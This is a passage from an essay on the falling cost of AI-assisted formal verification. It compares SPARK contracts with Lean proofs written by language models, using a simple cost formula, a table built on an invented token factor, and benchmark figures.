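The price of a given level of ability is falling even when the price per token stays the same. Claude Opus 5 costs as much per token as Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reports that it comes close to Claude Fable 5's ability at half the price. Models with similar success rates can differ much more in cost. In the RAIN experiment, DeepSeek-v4-flash succeeded in 89.8% of attempts, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 92.7% at about 36 times the cost.

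Cheaper tokens help long proofs more than contracts, because long proofs use more of them. A simple model of the cost is:

$$\text{cost} = w\,h + p\,T$$

where $w$ is the hourly cost of a supervisor, $h$ the hours of supervision, $p$ the price of a token and $T$ the number of tokens. Take Philipp's three modules, with supervision at 100 euros an hour, and suppose that proofs in Lean would have needed the same supervision and 20 times the tokens. The factor of 20 is invented for the example:

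| Token price | SPARK | Lean | Lean's cost relative to SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | €1,750 | €4,600 | 2.6 times |
| One tenth | €1,615 | €1,900 | 1.2 times |
| One hundredth | €1,602 | €1,630 | 1.02 times |

If tokens cost a hundredth of what they do today, the choice between SPARK contracts and proofs written by language models would hardly affect the bill. If the gap in token use were larger, prices would just have to fall for longer before the difference stopped mattering. An argument for SPARK based on token costs therefore gets weaker every year as prices fall.

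The table's most doubtful assumption is that both routes need equal supervision. If reviewing the Lean theorems took five hours longer than reviewing the contracts, it would add 500 euros to the Lean route, however cheap tokens became. If reviewing the contracts took sufficiently longer, SPARK would lose its cost advantage. Tolmach and Klaus, who sell this kind of work, expect specifications and models to become the main difficulty as proofs get cheaper. Spiwack's 50-line invariant was an early example of that difficulty.

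Cheap models may also fail where the work is hardest. Spiwack tried one to save on his allowance and calls the results disastrous. This seems to contradict the RAIN figures, but RAIN's theorems came from finished projects, in which people had already chosen the definitions and proved many of the lemmas, while Spiwack's agent had to design the program and the structure of the proof itself. With SPARK, a small model can do well on small tasks once it knows the conventions, as Qwen3-Coder did in the benchmark track, but no one has tried a small model on a module the size of FrodoKEM.
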